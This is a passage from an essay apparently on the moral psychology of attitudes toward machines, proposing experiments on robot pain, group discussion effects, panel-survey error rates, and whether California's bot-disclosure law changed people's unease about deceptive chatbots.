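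If people are applying the norm against causing needless pain, their ratings should depend on whether the robot feels pain, not on whether it has a face. Giving higher ratings to a robot that has a face but can't feel would be the mistake that worries Bryson, and giving low ratings to a plain robot that can feel would be the one in the bottom left-hand box of Prescott's table. The researchers would also have to ask participants what they believed, because some won't accept that a metal box can feel pain, even if they are told it can.

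This experiment can't show whether people are right about actual machines, because nobody knows which machines, if any, can feel. Judgments about responsibility are easier to check, because researchers can establish who gave a program its instructions and who could have stopped it.

Researchers could also test whether people's judgments survive discussion. Participants would judge a case such as the robot cat on their own, discuss it in small groups, and judge it again a month later. Other groups would discuss something unrelated, to show how much answers change anyway. A judgment that survives good objections is less likely to be just a reaction to a face, but people also give way to whoever speaks first or most confidently. To detect this, researchers could vary which opinion each group hears first. If every group ended up agreeing with its first speaker, the participants would have been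 following one another rather than a norm.

Interviewing the same people every year would show how many gain or lose a compunction, if they answer carefully. In the invented example, a sample of 1,000 would contain 600 people with the compunction and 400 without it. Over a year, 48 would lose it and only 8 would gain it. Careless answers could easily hide so few gains. If one person in twenty ticked the wrong box at the second interview, about 20 people who hadn't changed would seem to have gained the compunction, and about 30 would seem to have lost it. A third interview would help, because people rarely make the same mistake twice and a real change is more likely to last.

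Interviewers should also ask about the same act done by a person, such as an employee who lies about their identity to customers. If unease about the chatbot fades while unease about the employee stays the same, people have changed their minds about chatbots. If both fade, people have become more tolerant of deception.

A change in the law would allow a more direct test. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide what they are to sell something or influence a vote. Researchers could have interviewed Californians and people in neighbouring states before and after the law took effect, and asked how they would feel about using such a bot. If unease had grown only in California, and mainly among people who had heard of the law and thought others supported it, that would have been evidence that their intuitions were following the norm.
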